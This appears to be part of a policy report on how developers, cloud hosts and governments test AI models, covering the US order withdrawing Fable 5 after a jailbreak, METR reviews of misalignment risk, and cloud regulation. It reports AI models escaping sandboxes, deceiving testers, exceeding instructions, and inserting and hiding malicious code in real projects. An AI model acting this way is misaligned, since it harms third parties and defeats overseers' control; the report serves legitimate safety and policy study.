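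A duty on hosts could also lead developers to do less safety work. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a mathematical model in which a developer and a company that adapts its AI each choose how much to spend on safety. If a weak rule applies only to the second company, the developer may cut its safety spending by more than the second company adds, leaving the product less safe than with no rule. When suitable rules apply to both, each can invest knowing that the other must too. Hosts usually change an AI model less than the adapting company does in this scenario, so the result may not carry over exactly. But a developer that expected Amazon to find its model's faults could well test less itself.

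### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a host's test of a partner's model led to a government order that took the model off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June with filters meant to stop it from helping with hacking. Only selected organisations got access to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. AWS (2026) announced that customers could buy Fable through Bedrock.

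Within days, researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past Fable's filters. According to Fortune (2026), it is unclear whether they were testing on their own initiative or because the government had asked for feedback. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to unnamed sources. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

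At 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the Commerce Department. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for all users.

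The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any foreign person, but didn't ban them outright. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

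The department had not previously applied these powers to a model that people use over the internet. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had issued opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department sends such letters privately, so outsiders could not read its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department often sends such letters to chip exporters, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

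The government sent the letter to Anthropic, and the clouds acted at Anthropic's request. According to AWS's incident notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Other Claude models kept working. The government needed only one letter because the developer of a closed model can stop every authorised host. One letter could not have reached every host of Kimi K3, whose weights are public. Mayer Brown warns that if remote access now counts as an export, the same reasoning could extend to other companies that sell AI through the cloud. A host might then have to check every user's nationality.

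On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Anthropic restored its own services the next day and promised to restore access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

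The danger that prompted these events was probably small. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique made Fable identify several software flaws and write a demonstration attack for one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, also told Axios that the government's response was disproportionate. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the report instead of fixing the problem or pausing access.

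Amazon had found a real bypass, and its researchers were right to report it. Before acting, the government needed a comparison with models already on sale, which would not have taken long. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion. Anthropic has invited comments on the draft, which is sensible, since the companies writing it all sell models whose jailbreaks it would score.

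The episode also complicates the argument about conflicts of interest. Amazon reported the flaw to the government even though it had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and was selling Fable itself. Amazon also makes competing models, so it could have had a motive to report a rival's flaw, though Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about all the leading models, including those from other developers. One case doesn't show how Amazon would behave if it had to publish the result of every test.

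Officials soon asked another developer, OpenAI, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. One person told Axios that the Anthropic letter had created "a de-facto licensing regime". If the law required hosts to test models, officials would have a steady supply of findings to act on. Published criteria and a right of appeal would need to bind the government as well as the hosts.

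Few governments could use hosts this way. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, counted the locations where six large cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023. Only 30 countries had any, and China and the United States had 49 of the 101 locations. The count is three years old and doesn't show how many chips each location had. But the imbalance matters because a country without its own data centres would find it hard to impose a test on hosts abroad, and its citizens could lose access to a model overnight after a letter from the US government.

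### Security at smaller clouds

Spreading AI use across many small hosts would make it harder for one company or government to control, but would also put more of it on badly protected machines. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested the security of 32 clusters of machines at 25 AI cloud companies, using only publicly known flaws, some more than three years old. It told the companies what it found.

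At one company, SemiAnalysis could see information about other customers on the same machines. The software was more than two years out of date, and a control service on every machine was reachable from the internet. In an afternoon, the testers built an attack that let one customer run programs inside another customer's account. They tried it only on a second account of their own. A well-known inference platform that sells open models through OpenRouter was using the same machines.

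An attacker there could have read the prompts of that platform's customers, and perhaps changed the answers they received. For an insurer whose agent runs whatever commands the model returns, changed answers are as bad as a hijacked model. No test of the model would reveal the attack, because the attacker would replace the model's output and could leave its weights unchanged.

At another company, SemiAnalysis got a monitoring dashboard whose access key could read the logs of every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. At a third, it could list 532 names and addresses on an internal network that should have shown only its own. Either the companies confirmed the repairs or SemiAnalysis verified them, though Nanos and colleagues had to follow up with the first company for a few months. They know of only one specialist AI cloud, Together, that pays outsiders for reporting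 flaws.

SemiAnalysis sells research on these companies and promotes its own rating system, so it gains from dramatic findings. It doesn't name most of the companies, so customers can't tell which hosts to avoid. Among the hyperscalers, Azure ran an outdated Nvidia driver in the environments SemiAnalysis tested, although it passed several other checks that a low-rated company failed. Still, the hyperscalers have much more security staff, and all the large ones publish rules for outsiders who want to look for flaws.

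Refusing to host a risky model does less good if customers move to a host with weaker security. In the earlier Kimi K3 example, 396 of 990 ordinary companies found another host after the three hyperscalers turned the model down. If one in ten of those 396 chose a host with serious security flaws, about 40 companies would be running the same risky model on a badly run cloud instead of a well-run one.

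A security check could therefore do more for these customers than another test of the model, and it would cost a small host much less. SemiAnalysis gives away a program that checks a rented machine for outdated software in a few minutes. The program can't check how a company separates its customers from one another, so someone would also have to inspect that separation, ideally before the company could sell any model to the public.

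## Testing by developers and by governments

A model's developer has usually tested it before a host receives it, and a government may have tested it too. A host's test is worth paying for only if it finds something they missed, or if the host can act on a finding when the developer and government can't or won't.

### What only the developer can do

A developer can test a model during training by running the same hacking or biology tests on copies saved along the way, to see how fast an ability is growing. If the results are alarming, the developer can stop training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in at Hugging Face and preliminary evidence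 that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach "Critical", the top level on the company's scale for hacking ability.

A host's tests could not have prevented the break-in, because the model escaped from OpenAI's research environment before any cloud company was selling it. OpenAI now wants to intervene even earlier, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, the company argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those that aviation and nuclear companies make, though OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI.

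Developers can also fix what they find by changing the model itself, as Moonshot did when it limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Most of the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests comes late in development, so a developer can keep a copy without it and test what that copy can do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should test models before and after adding safeguards, and publish both results. They wrote the piece for FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety.

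A developer that tests only a model's capabilities, before adding safeguards, may approve the model because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, and then not know whether the same safeguards would hold in a stronger successor. If the developer tests only the safeguards, after adding them, it doesn't know how much harm a successful jailbreak would cause.

Bowen and colleagues tried the idea on four models that are now well out of date. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used WMDP's chemistry questions, which are mild enough for the models to answer. They rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send, and counted how often each model complied.

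| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge of chemistry, but GPT-4o disclosed much of it on request. Bowen and colleagues conclude that o1 looked safe to offer as a service as long as OpenAI protected the weights. They set their limits at 60 percent for knowledge and 20 percent for compliance, and acknowledge that both are arbitrary.

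The differences in knowledge are larger than the differences in scores. WMDP questions have four possible answers, so a model that answered at random would score about 25 percent. If a model answers at random whenever it lacks the knowledge, a score of 45 percent means it can answer about 27 percent of the questions without guessing, and a score of 73 percent means it can answer 64 percent. But these scores don't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Bowen and colleagues used a quiz because they couldn't test that directly, and a cloud company that resells a closed model has the same problem unless its contract gives it deeper access.

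A host could instead rely on the developer's published results, but in the 2025 survey these were patchy. OpenAI had reported both what a "low-refusal" version of o1 could do and how well the model's safeguards worked. Anthropic had reported only the first for Claude, and Google only the second for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1, so Microsoft had no developer results to compare with its own.

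### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that describes the model as a big improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was too deceptive. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking first.

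This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release, since OpenAI decided not to sell a stronger product that was almost ready. Its testers also found a kind of fault that most hosts would miss. A model is most likely to overstep its instructions when it works alone on a long task with access to other software. A tool like Microsoft's automated safety test isn't designed to detect this, because it mostly grades short exchanges for offensive or harmful content.

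However, OpenAI wrote the test, set the pass mark and judged the result. It confirmed the decision only after the Journal reported it, so without that story, customers might never have known that the model existed and failed. Outsiders also can't tell how many doubtful models passed. OpenAI probably found it easier to give up the successor because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month. A developer with nothing else new to sell would find the same decision harder.

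Shelving a model also doesn't make it harmless, since staff may keep using it. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as outside. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and defences against misuse once customers have it, which is the only stage that involves hosts.

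### What Anthropic missed in its own files

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' real systems. In each case, Claude was taking a hacking test built by an outside company. It had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of its tests.

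The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the set in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read, and Claude found no other incident of similar severity.

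Only the developer has records on this scale, so no host or government could have done that search. But Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was preparing files for an outsider, so an outside reviewer can help just by asking to see files. Anthropic also relied on its own model to read the transcripts in which that model might have misbehaved.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also reviewed the conclusions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment published in August of whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe. One part concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't hide dangerous abilities, and that the misbehaviour it already knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects everything it does and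 that nobody has noticed. If a model did turn out to be misaligned in some situations, Anthropic argues, monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe. One weakness Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

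METR agrees that risk is low, but its main reason for agreeing gets weaker as models become more capable, so reporting only the agreement would be misleading.

The doubt about methods can be put in numbers, all invented here. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high. If it is low, Anthropic's methods lead to a finding of "low" 95 percent of the time, and if it is high, they still lead to that finding 80 percent of the time. The chance that the risk is high, given a finding of "low", is then

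(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 8.6 percent

So the exercise has lowered the chance only from 10 to 8.6 percent. With better methods that wrongly lead to "low" only 20 percent of the time, the chance would fall to 2.3 percent. Anthropic would have reported the same conclusion in both cases, so an outside judgment of the method is worth having.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review. It did neither, though METR made some minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

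METR later got much more access to study whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic to a dangerous degree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agrees that catastrophic risk was low as of mid-July, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing.

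Outside reviewers seem to face a trade-off between how much access they get and how much they can publish. METR could publish its whole review when it had little access, but when it had a lot, it learned more and could share less of what it learned. Hosts would probably face the same trade-off if they demanded closer access to closed models, and they would have a harder time getting that access because they compete with the developers.

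Even so, the reviews have had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that a February report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Outside testers can also run out of hard enough tests. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, mostly through the same kind of connection a customer would use. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, so METR could not set an upper limit on its capabilities. A host that bought the same tasks could not have set one either.

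### How CAISI and UK AISI get access

CAISI and UK AISI depend on voluntary agreements to test closed models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements, with CAISI's predecessor, in August 2024. A developer may give the institutes a version with weaker safeguards or none, which few hosts would get. The institutes can test an open-weight model without an agreement by downloading its files, as CAISI could with DeepSeek's.

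Both institutes concentrate on dangers to national security, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, where they can use government experts and secret information. They also test models' safeguards by trying to break them. UK AISI does a good deal of work on whether models act outside their instructions or evade human supervision. Neither institute routinely checks how Azure or Fireworks has set up its copy of a model.

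CAISI had tested more than 40 models by spring 2026, roughly two a month since those first agreements. Microsoft's catalogue has about 1,900 entries, so even if all 40 were among them, CAISI would have tested about 2 percent. A few dozen of the most capable models account for most of the danger that CAISI looks for, so this low coverage is a smaller problem for hosts than the lack of published results. CAISI has published only a small part of this work, and much of what it has published is about Chinese models. A host that wants to know what CAISI found in a closed American model usually has to ask the developer.

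Testing at this depth can also go wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public models, and UK AISI had deliberately left it connected to the internet. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then to hide what it had done. UK AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. Most cloud companies would be wise to leave such tests to a few well-isolated laboratories.

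Neither institute can stop a release. If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer, publish the result, or pass it to officials who have legal powers. Some of those officials work in the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI and sent Anthropic the letter about Fable and Mythos.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

A week before Anthropic released those two models, President Trump signed an order that set up another American testing programme. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can hack. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted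 partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when those partners get the model, not when the public does, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out. The government could therefore see a model well over a month before customers do. The order does not publicly define "covered frontier model" or "trusted partner", and its benchmarks leave out biological and chemical weapons.

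Section 3(c) of the order rules out using the programme to create a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Because this includes "distribution", officials can't use this part of the order to make hosts such as Amazon or Microsoft get clearance before listing a model, and would need a different law to do so.

Ropes & Gray warn that voluntary programmes tend to become expected practice once most companies take part. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. Government officials would still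 make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

### How the programme has worked since

Events soon cast doubt on the promise of no licensing. The letter about Fable and Mythos went out ten days after Trump signed the order, and because it relied on export law, the disclaimer did not apply. Twelve days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of talks with two White House offices that deal with cybersecurity and science policy. OpenAI could formally have refused, but the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market.

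Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It invited AI companies to review the framework (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*). An official had confirmed that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but it was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

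The public therefore can't tell how many models have gone through the programme, how long the tests took or whether any result changed a release. OpenAI attributed its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra to its own standards, so that case doesn't show whether the tests had an effect. The secrecy also makes the programme much less useful to hosts. If Google wanted to list only models that had passed the NSA's benchmarks, the developer or officials would have to tell it privately which ones had.

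### The gap for open-weight models

MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the programme "apparently" excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes this to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group for start-ups against possible restrictions on Chinese models. He thinks they were right to oppose a general ban, but that the government went too far in exempting open models from review. Under the exemption, Meta would not have to submit Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights it plans to publish. In testing, that model's closed predecessor got onto the internet by mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this in August, nearly four weeks after putting the predecessor on sale.

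The usual argument for the exemption is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless, because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can get round a closed model's safeguards too, for example by fine-tuning. This is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and block the customer. A better reply is that the NSA's benchmarks measure hacking ability, which doesn't depend on safeguards. If anything, the result matters more for an open model, because everyone will soon have access to a version without safeguards.

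The government got Fable withdrawn three days after its release, but nobody can withdraw published weights. A bad test result can therefore stop the release of an open model only if it comes before the weights are published.

Including open models would have been hard in practice, though. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency and might get into trouble at home if they did. CAISI can test such models after release, as it did with DeepSeek's, but by then it can only warn people about a bad result. MacCarthy suggests banning models that fail the government's tests and having Hugging Face and the American cloud companies enforce the ban by refusing to host them.

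### China's mandatory filing system

China already requires companies to file generative AI services with the government before offering them to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply this requirement to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the filing system. Services used only by a company's own staff are exempt.

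The company does the first round of testing itself or hires someone to do it. A technical standard from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. It also sets pass marks, and no American host has published any. A national standard with similar contents replaced it in November 2025.

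| Test in the 2024 standard | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |
| Training text, checked by people | 4,000 samples | at least 96% acceptable |

The third test is a good idea that American companies could copy. Without it, a company could make almost any model look safe by having it refuse everything. The other pass marks are loose for tests of dangerous capabilities. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, or after answering 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse.

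The company sends its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which also tests the service and passes the file to Beijing. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot with batches of questions, many about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the process took months.

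The regulator publishes the name of each approved service, the company behind it, its location and the date, but no scores and no list of services that failed. It counted 302 approved services at the end of 2024, and the list has grown since. China has shown that a government can put hundreds of AI services through a mandatory check, partly by leaving most of the work to the companies.

China's approval process has not been shown to make models safe in the sense that CAISI means. DeepSeek and Moonshot both offer approved chatbots in China, yet CAISI found DeepSeek's R1-0528 easy to jailbreak, and the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. A model can refuse 95 percent of plainly worded questions and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak. The 31 risks in the standard mostly concern the content a model produces, and the standard doesn't test whether a model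 can break into a network. The duty also applies to the service that the Chinese public uses, so it doesn't stop a company from publishing weights for the rest of the world.

China's system has separate rules for companies that build on other developers' models. Under the 2024 standard, these companies must use a model that has already been through the filing process. A company that only calls an approved model over the internet can usually complete a shorter registration with the provincial office. The developer therefore bears most of the cost of testing, and the companies downstream mainly have to show that they chose an approved model. A law on American hosts could divide the work the same way but require better tests.

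### Developers, hosts and governments compared

In the table below, "government" means CAISI and UK AISI, unless it names someone else.

| | Developer | Host | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | low | mixed | high commercially, lower politically |
| Depth of access | complete | complete for open weights, limited for closed models | often good for closed models, complete for open weights |
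| Expertise | high, especially on its own models | high at a few large companies, low at most others | high on hacking and weapons |
| Open and foreign models | its own only | whatever it sells | any open model, closed ones by agreement |
| Speed | fastest | days for simple tests, weeks for deep ones | about a week at best, often longer |
| Power to refuse | complete until it publishes the weights | over its own service only | none of their own, but other agencies can act |
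| View of the model as served | its own service only | complete for models it runs itself | little |

Developers rate low on independence because they profit when their models pass, and even METR, an outside evaluator, needed Anthropic's permission for any access. Hosts get a mixed rating because their interests conflict. Amazon, for example, owns part of Anthropic, sells its models and competes with it. CAISI and UK AISI earn nothing from a launch, but they answer to politicians. The US Commerce Secretary, for example, used CAISI's DeepSeek results to promote American AI.

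Few testers can match a developer's access to its own models or its expertise in them, since it can test every stage of training, remove the safeguards and search its own records. The government institutes come second on the most dangerous subjects, where the right answers may be secret. Microsoft has a serious red team, but few inference platforms are likely to have anything like it. With open weights, all of these testers have the same access and differ only in skill.

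The ranking changes for foreign models. Few foreign developers will send an unreleased model to the US government, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for R1. When Azure adds such a model, Microsoft may be the only company in the chain with both a reason and the means to test it before customers use it. CAISI could test it better, but it handles about two models a month and chooses them on national security grounds, so it may never test a model that is merely popular.

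Developers can test fastest because they can start while the model is still training. A host usually starts when the model is finished, so all of its testing time delays the sale unless the developer supplies a copy early. CAISI and UK AISI needed a week for even a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3.

Developers have the most power to block a model, because a closed model that OpenAI shelves isn't for sale anywhere. When a host refuses a model, customers can often find it elsewhere. The government testing institutes can't refuse a model, though the Fable letter showed that another part of the American government can withdraw a closed model worldwide within hours. Developers, hosts and governments all have little power over open weights that are already on the internet.

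Hosts do best in the last row. Neither OpenAI's tests before release nor a government's would have revealed the fault in Azure's copy of gpt-oss-120b, because the fault was in Azure's own setup. Nor would those tests reveal that a host had left a filter off, or that a compressed copy refuses less often than the original.

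## Laws and proposals that put duties on cloud companies

Neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act requires a host to test another company's model before selling access to it. Lawmakers who have tried to put duties on cloud companies have mostly wanted to know who was renting enough chips to train a powerful model. In 2026, American proposals turned to the models that clouds sell, and most of these proposals concern Chinese models.

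### Regulating through the cloud

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies that rent out computing power could help AI regulators the way airlines and banks help other regulators. Airlines must keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board some passengers. Banks have similar duties, meant to stop money laundering.

The paper proposes four roles for cloud companies. They would secure their machines against theft of model weights, record how much computing each customer uses, verify certain facts about customers and their work, and in some cases enforce the rules by cutting a customer off.

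Much of this requires no access to customers' content, because billing records already show how much computing each customer uses. Suppose a customer rents 32,000 H200s for 90 days. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. The total is then

32,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁶ operations

American officials have used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for the most powerful models. The pattern of chip use helps to distinguish training from inference (answering users' requests), because training keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while inference rises and falls with demand.

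A cloud company can't tell from such data what text a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues say the company would need direct access to the customer's code and data to find out, though special hardware might one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. They also acknowledge that customers may disguise their work, and could respond to strict rules in one country by moving to another.

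The paper covers very large training runs and leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models, adding only that the same roles could help if a government wanted to regulate those services too. Counting operations would be almost useless for regulating them, because a dangerous model could do harm long before a host had used 10²⁶ operations to run it. Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so Kimi K3 needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A host would have to process 480 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, nearly five times what OpenRouter routes in a month across all its models.

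The other roles carry over better. A host can record which version of a model it serves and test that version. One of the paper's examples of enforcement is refusing to deploy an unlicensed model, for which a host would only have to check a certificate issued by someone else, as an airline checks a passport.

### Rules about who the customer is

In 2023, Chinese companies could rent over the internet the American chips they were not allowed to buy, and American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed closing this gap with checks like those banks make on new clients. The government would set a computing threshold and review it regularly. Above that threshold, cloud companies would have to check customers' identities, keep records and report customers who matched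 a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and try to persuade other countries to adopt it.

Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, partly because it would push China to build its own capacity, which American officials could not monitor. A cloud company can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can retrieve an exported chip. Egan and Heim recognised that a customer might split a training run between several cloud companies to stay below the threshold, so the companies would have to share information.

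In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the cloud company would have had to tell the department within 15 days. The department could then have restricted or closed accounts. Industry groups objected that foreign customers would move to other countries' clouds.

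The proposal covered services on which customers can run software that is "not predefined". That clearly includes rented servers, but arguably not a catalogue service such as Bedrock, where the customer picks a model that Amazon has already installed. Commerce had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it, Joe Biden's order on AI. That removed the basis for reporting on training runs. The other order, which Trump issued in 2021, covered identity checks.

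California's legislature passed similar duties in 2024 in SB 1047, a bill about the most expensive AI models. The duties applied to operators of clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to 50,000 to 100,000 H200s, depending on the precision. If a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose. It also had to assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, reassess returning customers, and keep records for seven years. The operator had to be able to promptly shut down all the machines that customer was using to train or operate models.

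The shutdown duty came closest to regulating hosting, because it covered operating a model as well as training it. But the bill required only a shutdown switch and didn't make the cloud company test the model. A company can also run Kimi K3 on a dozen H200s, far too few to train a covered model. The switch is itself a risk, since an intruder or an overcautious employee could use it to shut down a hospital's software.

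Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in risky settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, puts its safety duties on developers and has no equivalent of the cluster rules.

BIS finally issued an export control covering remote customers in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to Chinese-owned customers. The limit is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Linked sites count together, which makes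 it harder to avoid the limit by splitting the work, at least within one company.

Data centres will have to find out where their customers' parent companies are based, so the rule does much of what a know-your-customer requirement would do. It has little effect on which models Americans can use, because an American insurer running K3 on an American cloud isn't a Chinese customer. Moonshot would need to stay under the limit when it rents chips abroad, but 760 H200s could hold about 60 copies of K3. The rule also formally rescinded most of a January 2025 regulation that had created an export category for model weights.

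### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, but puts the duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under its own name. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the provider. Amazon therefore doesn't become the provider of Kimi K3 by selling access to it on Bedrock, as long as Moonshot is the one that put K3 on the market.

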